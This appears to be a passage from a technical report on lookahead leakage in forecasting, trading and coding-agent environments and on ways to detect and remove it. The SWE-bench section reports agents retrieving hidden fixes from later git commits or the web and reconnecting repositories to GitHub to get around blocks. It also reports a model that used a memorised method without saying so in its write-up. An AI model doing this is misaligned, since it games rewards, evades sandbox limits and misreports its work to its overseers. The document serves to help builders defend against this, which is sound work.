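Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves are old, unedited and correctly dated. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 ranked pages about the city's Institute of Virology prominently, though the institute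 became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

Paleka and colleagues treat such rankings as strong hints of leakage but not proof, because nobody can rerun the 2018 search engine for comparison. The rankings probably arise because a ranking model trained on later text and clicks has learned which old pages turned out to matter. The replacement test from the previous section doesn't work here, since a builder cannot scramble the later data used to train Google's ranking model.

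### What the agent should search instead

The most thorough remedy for edited pages is a frozen corpus, a collection of pages saved with the date of each capture. The agent reads it the same way it reads the point-in-time tables described earlier, so nothing on a page, including sidebars and edits, is newer than its capture date. However, pages that nobody saved in time are missing. Later information can also leak in if the builder chooses which pages to include after learning the outcomes. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen snapshots but did not test them, so the case for them is based on how they work, not on a measured drop in leakage.

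A frozen corpus can still leak later information through the way its pages are ranked. El Lahib and colleagues describe a benchmark from the forecasting company FutureSearch that saved its pages before the questions resolved but ranked them with live Google search. The order of the results could therefore reflect what became important later, even though the text contained no later information.

Simple keyword ranking avoids this. A common version, TF-IDF, scores document $d$ for query $q$ by

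$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{tf}(w,d)\,\log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is how often the word $w$ appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words count for more, and the formula itself contains no information about world events. The builder should count $N$ and $n_w$ only over documents available at the simulated date, because counting over the whole collection leaks later information, just as scaling a price column over the whole record does. Paleka and colleagues warn that keyword ranking may give much worse results than a modern search engine. A ranking model trained before the simulated date is a possible compromise.

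Filtering is easier to add to an existing system. A language model reads each search result and discards those with later information. The model will miss some, and it can't correct the ranking of the results. Filtering also introduces a bias, because discarding a whole article can remove earlier evidence that would have misled the forecaster. Suppose the May article in the earlier example of the two governments had called a meeting unlikely before its July edit. A forecaster reading it in June would have lowered the forecast. The filter removes the whole article because of the July line, so the agent never reads the misleading evidence and looks more accurate than it would have been in June.

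Checking individual claims discards less information, because a page with one leaked line can still contribute its other facts. In a system by Zhang, Chen and Stadie, the model drafts a forecast, a checker removes claims that were not yet public, the model searches again, and the final forecast may use only the claims that passed. On 1,942 older questions, this reduced the share of reasoning that came from later information by 83% to 89% compared with date-filtered search alone, and lowered accuracy (measured as 100% minus the squared error) by 0.3 to 1.5 points. On the 827 newer questions, that share was still between 2.7% and 4.2%. The method also depends on the model writing down the claims that influenced it.

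A frozen corpus with keyword ranking is safer for training, because the agent has thousands of chances to find a leak. Filters and claim checks are more useful for auditing a sample of the results, or for a test that has to use live search.

Even a perfectly dated corpus may contain other people's forecasts of the same event. Using them isn't lookahead, since anyone could have read them at the time. But if the agent can look up a prediction market's odds, matching the market is weak evidence of its own skill.

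### The fix in the repository's history

SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of repository tasks like those described earlier, with real bug reports and hidden tests. Its builders made each task by copying a public repository and resetting it to an old commit. In Git, the standard system for storing code history, resetting only moves a pointer. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that even if someone deletes the branches leading to later commits, those commits stay in storage until a separate clean-up step removes them.

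In 2025, SWE-bench users noticed that agents were listing a repository's whole commit history, including later commits, and finding the fix there. The SWE-bench team said a bug in its clean-up code was responsible. The team believed the bug had affected a tiny fraction of runs, but it had only done a quick initial search and did not yet have an automatic way to check stored runs.

Two later checks also suggest that the effect on scores was small at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its own runs of five models on 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had screened for quality. Claude Opus 4 looked at later commits, but never at the fix for its own task. OpenAI's o3 twice solved a task by getting newer code from the internet. CAISI reports that models solved the task through such lookups in at least 0.1% of runs.

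The SWE-bench team (2025) compared solutions submitted to SWE-bench Verified with the original fixes. On average, 6.7% of a submission's solutions contained the original fix word for word, ignoring comments, and no submission exceeded 13% apart from one with a wrongly uploaded file. The team now queries any submission above 20%. This check takes little effort, but it misses an agent that reads the fix and rewrites it, and a one-line fix can match by chance.

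The team removed the later history from its task images, the saved disk contents that each sandbox starts from. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, further clean-up followed in early 2026. But old copies remained in use, including at Cursor, the coding-tool company where Jain did an audit that year.

The problem was much larger by the time Cursor had a language model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of the runs and in the repository's history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. After Cursor removed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

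Opus 4.8 got about 55 of its 87 points from retrieved fixes but lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it could evidently solve most of those bugs itself. For a benchmark, the 14-point drop is what matters, but in training every retrieved fix earns a full reward, even when the model could have fixed the bug itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of them once the site was blocked.

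The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on uncleaned SWE-bench images tended to earn its rewards by looking at future commits. The developers then cleaned their training images. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that, later in training, got around a block on the obvious route by reconnecting the local copy to GitHub or downloading the history again. After the developers improved their blocker, they read through runs by hand and found almost no such behaviour.

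The habit can also persist in an environment where it no longer works. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks with the network blocked and all later history removed. All but Claude Opus 4.8 still looked for the answer. Gui believes the models learned this in leaky training environments. That fits the two training reports, but Gui observed only finished models and so did not test this explanation.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that explicitly telling the agent to write its own solution greatly reduced such shortcuts in three open-weight models, with little loss of ability. It warns, however, that instructions cannot replace a properly isolated sandbox.

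### Checking a sandbox

A builder can use the following procedure to check a sandbox before training. It is written for code repositories, but most of the steps also apply to sandboxes for forecasting or trading agents that can run commands.

1. Start the sandbox exactly as the agent will get it, with the same image, user account and tools. A correct build script proves little if the training run uses an older image.
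2. List every commit in storage, including those that no branch leads to, and compare the list with the ancestors of the starting commit. Anything extra is a leak. Commit dates are a poor substitute, because a commit may have an early date and join the main code much later.
3. Search the whole disk for distinctive lines from the original fix and the hidden tests, including temporary folders and package caches. For a forecasting agent, search for the outcomes.
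4. Look for installed software that is newer than the simulated date. In one of Jain's cases, the agent tried to reproduce a bug in a tool called jq, but the sandbox had a later version in which the bug no longer appeared. The agent concluded that a fix existed and went looking for it. A system clock set to today gives a similar hint.
5. Try to reach the outside world with every tool the agent has, including web tools that run on another machine. Package registries need the same attention as code-hosting sites, because o3 in CAISI's runs installed the newest release of a library and read the fix in its source. Cursor's stricter setup still allowed registries, so its lower scores may include some leakage.
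6. Plant a leak, such as one later commit in a copy of the repository, and confirm that the checks find it.
7. Run a strong agent on the hardest tasks and read what it did. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists behaviour to look for, such as downloading a patch, searching for the exact title of the bug report, or going through the history for a later fix. Count failed attempts too, since they show what the agent will do if a route opens.

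For the last step, CAISI recommends using several language models as reviewers, giving them the intended solution, and having people check what they flag. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline.

If step 2 finds later commits, there are two common ways to remove them. Cursor deletes the history before the agent starts, makes the code a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original only for grading. Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, keeps the history up to the starting commit. It removes all other branches and pointers, clears Git's log of past positions, and then deletes every commit that can no longer be reached. The first method is harder to get wrong, but the second lets the agent use old commits to understand the code, as a programmer would.

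Neither repair affects what the model learned before it entered the sandbox. In one of Gui's runs, a model working on the video software FFmpeg recalled that the project had later fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. The network block stopped the download but did not remove the model's memory of the fix.

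## Measuring what a language model remembers of the period

Gui's model remembered the FFmpeg fix from its training text, and the same problem affects any replay of a period that a model's training text covers. When a company's shares jump, journalists and investors write about it, and some of those articles end up in the training data. A model that later has to predict the same jump can draw on them, even if that exact question never appeared in its training text. Cleaning the environment's tables, search results and files does not remove this memory, because it is stored in the model's weights.

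Even a vague memory helps a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat the model's forecast $P$ as a mixture of the honest forecast $h$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 or 0:

$$P = (1-w)\,h + w\,y$$

Here $h$ is the forecast the model would make without memory of the outcome $y$, and $w$ is the fraction of the distance from $h$ to $y$ that memory moves it. The squared error falls from $(h-y)^2$ to $(1-w)^2(h-y)^2$, so memory removes a share $w(2-w)$ of it. For an event that happened, a forecast of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, it becomes 0.7 and the error drops to 0.09. Memory has then removed three quarters of the error, although the model may be unable to state the outcome when asked.

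### Stated and measured cutoffs

The simplest precaution is to replay only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues explain why the published cutoff date is a weak guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. Developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. The date may cover only the main training text and not the human feedback collected later, which adds a little more recent information. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no date.

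Paleka and colleagues give the example of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model named the correct date, 15 November, and the summit in San Francisco. The meeting was announced only on 8 November, after the stated cutoff. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model was trained on later data, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

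The system prompt can also leak information from after the model's training cutoff. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

More recent work estimates the date by asking the model about facts from each period and finding where its accuracy drops. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, each about a financial fact that first became public that month. It fits accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, falls in a straight line and ends at a low level, and takes the first month at the low level as the boundary. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 dated facts about the US economy and looks for the last quarter in which accuracy stays above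 the midpoint between the model's earlier level and chance. *LLMLagBench* (2025) also uses time-sensitive factual questions.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | *FinCutBench* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | *FinCutBench* |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
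| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | *LLMLagBench* |

Some stated cutoff dates are too late and others are too early. A date that is too late makes the builder discard usable history, ten quarters of it for Llama 3.3. A date that is too early is the more serious error because it can let leakage into the environment. For example, a replay of March and April 2026 would look safe for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's training data probably includes some of what happened in those months.

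Knowledge also tends to fade gradually. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the model's stated cutoff. The boundary also varied by subject. It was March 2026 for the course of the markets, June for industry news, and August for economic data and policy. Even the low level may be above chance, so a model can still have learned individual facts from after its boundary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. The measured boundary matches the earlier date, but a careful builder should use the later one.

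Paleka and colleagues note that the only strict limit is the model's release date, if the weights and system prompt do not change afterwards. As a compromise, they suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, the two rules give nearly the same date.

### Asking for the outcome

A builder can also ask the model directly for the outcomes the environment will reward. The questions need care because many can be answered without memory. In Qian and colleagues' collection, repeating last month's value gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and the Federal Reserve left interest rates unchanged in 78% of months. The researchers left those numerical facts out of the score and gave equal weight to rises, cuts and unchanged rates. Guessing then scores about 27%, while GPT-5 scored 76%.

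Asking the model whether it knows the outcome works much worse. GPT-5 marked only 38% of the facts as known. Within its measured knowledge period, it picked the right value for 75% of the facts it had marked as unknown, compared with 33% for facts from after that period. If 33% is its accuracy when guessing, it must have memorized about 63% of the facts from within the period that it marked as unknown. For example, it marked Intel's closing price for January 2021 as unknown but chose the correct price from four options.

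Builders often tell the model to answer as if the date were earlier. When Qian and colleagues did this, the share of GPT-5's answers containing claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. An agent's forecasts can therefore depend on memory even when its written reasoning presents the future as unknown.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report even stronger recall. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 with 2,000 questions about the markets between January 2022 and June 2023. The average scores were 85% for share prices, 90% for price trends, 90% for market performance and 93% for the effects of news events. A price within 1% of the true value earned a full point, and one within 3% earned half a point.

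The price questions are the most informative, since it is hard to guess Nvidia's closing price on one day in March 2022 to within 1%. Some of the other questions are easier to guess. For the one about how Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter affected Tesla's shares, an informed reader would guess that they fell. All the questions cover the period before GPT-4o's cutoff, so there are none about later events to measure how well the model does by informed guessing.

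The 85% for prices is also hard to reconcile with Qian and colleagues' results. In their test, GPT-4o picked the right month-end share price only 33% of the time from four options spaced about one typical monthly move apart. Part of the gap may arise because their questions run from 1999 to 2026, including months after GPT-4o's cutoff, and cover 50 companies, some of them probably less discussed than Nvidia or Tesla. But a model that can state most prices to within 3% should still score well on such a test.

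A high recall score shows that the model remembers facts from the period, but the agent may not use them when it trades or forecasts. A low score does not rule out leakage, because a memory too weak for the model to state the fact can still shift its probability estimates toward the actual outcome.

### Changing the inputs

A builder can test whether an agent relies on its memory by altering what it observes and checking whether its decision changes. For example, if the builder replaces a good earnings report with a bad one, an agent that reasons from the data should react, while one that remembers the share price rising may buy anyway.

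Li, Zeng and colleagues tried this on five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, at 30 moments for each of ten well-known stocks. They rewrote or removed major events, replaced prices with averages or random walks, and changed technical indicators and company figures. The share of predictions that stayed the same ranged from 69% for an agent called TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem. Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly repeating memorised patterns.

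This conclusion goes too far, because an agent can ignore its inputs without remembering anything. Imagine one that predicts "up" nine times in ten, at random. Its predictions for the original and the altered data will agree with probability

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

which is the same as FinMem's figure. Some of the changes may also have been irrelevant to a sensible decision.

The test would be much more informative if researchers also checked whether the unchanged predictions were right more often than the agent's general tendencies would explain, and repeated the test on dates after the model's release. On those dates, an agent that relied on memory should start to respond to the data, while an agent that simply ignores its inputs will respond no more than before. Reinforcement learning may teach the agent to rely more on memory, so the test is also worth repeating afterward.

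### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

If memory inflates a score, the score should fall once the replay passes the model's training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues ran the same five agents on NASDAQ-100 stocks in two six-month periods: April to September 2021, which is well within GPT-4o's training data, and July to December 2024, which is after its October 2023 cutoff. The market rose almost equally in both periods, by 13.79% and 13.35%.

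All five agents did much worse in the later period. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% (QuantAgent) to 62% (FinCON), and their total returns fell by 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem). The agents therefore kept between 28% and 50% of their original returns, although the paper's introduction describes the returns as collapsing to a "statistical zero".

Memory is a plausible cause of the drop, but two periods with the same market return can still differ in how much prices fluctuated, which stocks led and how long trends lasted. If the list of stocks was recent, survivorship bias would have helped the agents more in 2021 than in 2024. The agents' developers may also have tuned them on data from the earlier years, in which case part of the drop is ordinary overfitting. The experiment did not include an agent without memory of 2021, which would have shown how much harder the later period was.

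Li, Wan and colleagues did include such a comparison when they studied company earnings, and it changed the conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol could recall 87% of the earnings per share published before its knowledge began to fade, but only 31% of those published after its boundary. When it forecast the same earnings from information available before each quarter began, its average error was 0.14% of the share price for the earlier earnings and 0.30% for the later ones. The error of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, rose by about the same amount on the same questions, because the later earnings were harder to predict. Without that comparison, the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's error would have looked like the loss of a large advantage from memory. There was no sign that remembering most of the earlier results had improved its forecasts.

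Zhang and Stadie found that a plain comparison can also raise a false alarm. They took five leading models and questions from the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They then split each model's questions by date. To allow for difficulty, they scored every forecast $P$ against the crowd's forecast $c$ for the same question:

$$s = (c-y)^2 - (P-y)^2$$

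Four of the five models scored significantly better on their earlier questions, by 0.044 to 0.061, although they should not have memorized the answers to either group. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency. A model's training data covers the world just before its cutoff better than it covers later developments, so even without leakage, its forecasts get worse as the questions move further past the cutoff.

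Their interpretation assumes that the stated cutoffs are right, and a 30-day margin would be too short for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. To check this, they scored all five models over the same window of dates. The gaps shrank together, which would be surprising if each model had its own leak.

### Estimating the effect of memory at the cutoff

Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate memory from recency and skill. Let $g$ be the time from the model's cutoff to the day a question resolves, so that $g$ is negative for questions the model may remember. Let $x$ be a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model, such as the crowd's forecast. The average squared error $m$ is then

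$$m(x,g) = m_0(x,g) - L(x,g)$$

where $m_0$ is the error the model would make honestly and $L$ is the reduction due to memory. A backtest reveals only $m$. If the measured error before the cutoff is 0.18, memory may have contributed anything from 0 to 0.82, and testing more questions does not narrow the range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff are therefore no proof of a clean backtest, since a leak and a change in difficulty can cancel out.

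One way to get an estimate is to look only at questions close to the cutoff. Recency should change the honest error gradually from week to week, whereas memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at that point measures the effect of memory there:

$$m(x,0^+) - m(x,0^-) = L(x,0^-)$$

Here $0^-$ stands for a moment just before the cutoff and $0^+$ for a moment just after it.

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the error without leakage changes smoothly across the cutoff, that the model has no memory of later outcomes, and that the cutoff date is correct. It measures the effect only near the cutoff. If the training data thins out over several months, as Claude Haiku 5.5's results suggest, the jump shrinks and the test can miss a leak.

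A second model allows an estimate for the whole earlier period. This control must have no memory of any outcome in the test, and its honest error must change over time by the same amount as that of the model under audit. After adjusting both models' results to the same mix of questions, the estimated inflation is

$$B = (\bar m_{\text{after}} - \bar m_{\text{before}})_{\text{audited}} - (\bar m_{\text{after}} - \bar m_{\text{before}})_{\text{control}}$$

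Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.15 in the earlier period to 0.21 in the later one, while the control's rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The inflation is $0.06 - 0.04 = 0.02$, so the audited model's corrected error for the earlier period is $0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17$. The control can be less accurate overall without changing this estimate, because a constant difference in error cancels out.

However, the method is misleading if the control is too weak. A model that knows little about recent events has no recency advantage to lose, so the audited model's advantage is wrongly counted as memory. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a deliberately poor control, the estimate for one Qwen model rose to 0.055. With GPT-5, a better-matched control, they found no significant sign of memory.

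This matters for another result in *FinCutBench*. Four models ranked 30 US stocks and funds by expected return, and after each model's boundary, its rank correlation with actual returns fell relative to Qwen2.5-72B, by 0.33 on average. The drop was statistically significant in the US market but not in the Chinese market. However, the control was an older model, and three of the four models had only three months of data after the boundary, so part of the US drop could be an effect of recency.

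### Planting a memory on purpose

Researchers can test these methods on models they have trained to remember a chosen period. Li, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on data for the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index from January 2020 to December 2022. On data from January to June 2022, accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 55% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. On unseen data, accuracy fell by a relative 22% for Qwen and 18% for Llama.

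The test months lay inside the training period, so the higher accuracy shows only that a model does better on data it has trained on, not how much ordinary pretraining inflates a backtest. On unseen data, the model did worse than before. If it had only memorised some outcomes, its accuracy on new dates should have stayed about the same, so the drop suggests that it had also overfitted to patterns from 2020 to 2022 that no longer held.

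Zhang and Stadie designed their version so that they knew how much of the gain came from memory. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of text, which included news-style documents about forecasting questions that had resolved before an artificial cutoff in April 2026. The documents stated the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other, so both copies gained the same recent background knowledge but only one could remember the answers. For each of 988 questions, they randomly chose whether the copies were trained on 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 such documents.

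One document containing the outcome reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no such documents showed no effect. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. An average can therefore hide a large effect on surprising events, which are usually the ones that make a forecaster or trader look skilled.

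The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052 in the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. There was no significant jump at a false cutoff 120 days earlier. The method therefore located the leak correctly but overstated its size, since the true average benefit per question was 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model more inclined to answer "no" in general. That hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the jump larger. Zhang and Stadie therefore advise reading a jump as the total disturbance at the cutoff, and not subtracting it from the score as if each question were inflated by that amount.

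### Results for released models

For released models, Zhang and Stadie combined the two methods by measuring how much the difference between a model and its controls jumped, within 90 days of the cutoff. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and none showed a significant jump at its own cutoff.

A stricter comparison did show evidence of a leak for GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 made before the events happened, so they cannot contain memory of the outcomes. Measured against these forecasts, GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.057 to 0.124. This is decent evidence, though it depends on only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and the advantage jumped by as much as 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. The comparison with other companies' models had shown a drop of only 0.034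 at the December 2025 cutoff.

The tests of the four models could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.05 to 0.11, so a test that found nothing does not rule out a leak far larger than the 0.002 margin of Afifi and colleagues' model. A builder who wants to claim a gain as small as 0.002 needs to test on events from after the model's release, hide the period from the model, or train a model that never saw it.

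The same test works well when contamination is heavy. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the share solved on the first attempt dropped by 9.0 percentage points at GPT-4o's cutoff and by 9.5 points at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Neither model's score changed significantly at any other date tested.

### A research discovery the model already knew

Memorization causes the same problem outside finance and forecasting. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data and flawed tests as reasons for dropping the coding benchmark.

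Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more recent test by Epoch AI, in which an agent must invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

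By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but the model's own write-up did not mention the technique. Owen and Bye attribute most of the score to memorisation, partly because the agent had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Judged by scores alone, GPT-6 Astra would have seemed better at inventing methods than GPT-5.6 Sol.

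However, remembering the method did not guarantee success. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments, and neither of the newer models matched the original paper's result. When a model already knows the idea, a low score can still reveal a weakness in implementing it, but we can't use the score to judge whether the model could have come up with the idea itself.

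## Hiding the period from the model or training a model that never saw it

If a model remembers the replayed period, the builder can wait for new events, but then has only the months since the model's release to work with. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, divide an investor's work among 44 agents and conclude that such systems "cannot be completely backtested", because the models' training text contains the history of the markets. Other researchers have tried to keep the historical record usable by disguising it, training models on older text, correcting the model's output, or checking and penalising what it writes.

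### Masking names and dates

The easiest remedy is to replace whatever identifies the period. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) replaces Apple's ticker with a code such as STOCK_0026, and does the same for the names of companies, products and people in the news. Four language-model agents then score every stock in the S&P 500, a neural network combines the scores with the agents' written reasons, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning divides the money among 20 stocks.

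The system trained on data up to September 2024. From January to 1 August 2025, its Sharpe ratio averaged 1.40 over 20 random seeds, compared with 0.64 for a fund that tracks the index. Without the language models' contribution, the system's ratio was 1.14.

A masked system can therefore perform well for seven months, but Jeon and Lee's comparisons include no run with the names visible, so how much the masking mattered is unknown. The period is also short, at 145 trading days, which gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{252/145} \approx 1.3$. The spread of 0.22 that Jeon and Lee report covers only differences between random seeds.

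They also shuffled the combined scores among the stocks, and the scores' correlation with later returns fell from 0.015 to almost zero. They take this as a sign that the original signal was legitimate, though they concede that the test doesn't rule out every leak. The test is weaker than they concede, because shuffling would remove the correlation even if the signal came from the model's memory of the period.

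*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares masked with unmasked trading on 300 large Chinese stocks. The agent sees only prices and figures derived from them. In masked trading, codes replace real names and dates. The software translates the codes whenever the agent uses a tool, so the results don't reveal what they stand for, and it reshuffles them between episodes. With names visible, one model justified a purchase by calling the company a "defensive blue-chip", which it could not have learned from the prices. When it was given the same numbers under a code, it declined to trade in all 25 cases.

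They then ran the model Step-3.5-Flash through ten periods of about 43 trading days, only one of which fell entirely after its knowledge cutoff. The table gives its median return.

| What the agent receives | Names and dates visible | Names and dates masked |
|---|---|---|
| Only stock identifiers and its own account | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A prepared table of indicators | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Research tools | −2.11% | −1.83% |

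In the first row, the names alone were enough to make the model trade, and without them it kept its cash. But masking changed what the model wrote far more than what it earned, so whatever Step-3.5-Flash remembered about these stocks was apparently worth little money. The result does not show whether the same would be true of a model with better recall, or of American companies that the press covers more.

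Masking also removes knowledge the agent should have. An investor in 2019 knew that Apple made phones and had survived earlier slumps, but an agent given masked data knows neither. Masking is useless in many environments. Forecasting whether two governments will meet requires knowing which governments they are, and a model can recognise a well-known code repository from its code.

### Whether a model can see through the mask

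A model may still recognise a stock from its numbers. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models the masked data for 200 combinations of stock and date and asked them to identify both. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the stock (in five guesses) and the date (to within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases.

Zhu and colleagues regard these rates as close to random guessing, but the best model seems to have done better than that at identifying the stock. Five random guesses among 300 stocks would succeed 1.7% of the time, and the best model succeeded about six times as often, perhaps by first working out the sector or the segment of the exchange. Models can therefore re-identify some masked stocks, though they rarely found the date as well, and an agent needs both to recall an outcome. However, the test was a single attempt,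 and an agent in training goes through the same series many times and earns more reward whenever it recognises one.

Zhu and colleagues left the numbers unchanged, and a builder could disguise those too. The simplest way is an affine transformation, which multiplies every value by one constant and adds another:

$$y_t = a x_t + b$$

This is attractive because it preserves the relationships that an agent should learn. If trading volume explains 2% of the variation in the next day's return, it also explains 2% of the variation in the transformed return. Unfortunately the same property lets an outsider identify the series. For any other series $z$,

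$$\operatorname{corr}(ax+b,\,z) = \frac{a\,\operatorname{cov}(x,z)}{|a|\,\sigma_x\,\sigma_z} = \pm\operatorname{corr}(x,z)$$

with a plus sign if $a$ is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. If $z$ is the original series, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1.

With $a=-0.5$ and $b=0.2$, an agent sees daily returns of 1%, −2%, 3% and 0% as −0.3%, 1.2%, −1.3% and 0.2%, which look like another stock's returns. But subtracting each series' average and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same numbers with opposite signs.

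Anyone with a price database can identthe disguised series by comparing it with every window of every stock's history and looking for a correlation of 1 or −1. The match is easy to spot because unrelated returns over 60 days typically correlate by only about $1/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.13$. Adding noise gives limited protection. Noise as large as the returns themselves lowers the correlation with the original to 0.71, which is still higher than the roughly 0.6 expected for the best accidental match among a few million unrelated windows if returns are roughly normal. Much more noise would hide the series, but it would also hide the patterns that the agent is supposed to find.

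A language model is unlikely to carry out this search unaided, but an agent with a Python sandbox could if a price file had been left there by mistake. A model might also recognise a famous shape, such as the crash and rebound of early 2020, without calculating anything. The transformation does block recall of exact values, such as a closing price.

Rescaling and shifting the returns also changes things that matter to a trader. With a risk-free rate of zero, the Sharpe ratio of holding the asset changes from $\mu/\sigma$ to $(a\mu+b)/(|a|\sigma)$, so a shift can turn a losing asset into a winning one. A negative $a$ turns crashes into sudden rallies. Shrinking the returns makes a fixed trading fee larger relative to them. The builder can avoid these distortions by computing the reward from the original returns, but then the rewards no longer match the returns the agent observes.

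### Models trained only on older text

A model whose training text ends before the replay begins cannot have memorized the events in it, so the names don't have to be hidden. Zhang, Chen and Stadie list three families of such models: Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT. The developers of each family sort the training text by date and train a separate model for each cutoff.

A builder who needs an agent that can plan research, use tools and write code would have to give up much of that ability to use a model trained only on text from before the period. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) gives two reasons why such a model is unlikely to reach frontier quality. Training one that good just to run backtests would probably cost too much. There may also not be enough older text, because current models learn from trillions of tokens (words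 or parts of words), many of them collected recently.

Training a separate model for each cutoff adds to the expense. Replaying 2010 to 2020 with yearly models takes eleven models, and by each December the model in use is almost a year out of date. The environment can supply the missing news, but a policy trained on one year's model doesn't automatically transfer to the next year's.

A model described as trained on older text may still have seen later information. A web page from 2012 may contain a line that somebody added in 2015, as in the search results described earlier. Examples that teach the model to follow instructions can also reveal later information if people or newer models wrote them after the cutoff. A builder should test such a model with the dated questions from the previous section before relying on it.

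### Subtracting the memory from the output

Two other methods leave the model's weights alone and change its choice of words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, calculate these scores twice. The first prompt contains the financial data for the decision. The second contains only the company, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. Their method, FinCAD, then combines the two:

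$$s = (1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with data}} - \alpha\,s_{\text{memory}}$$

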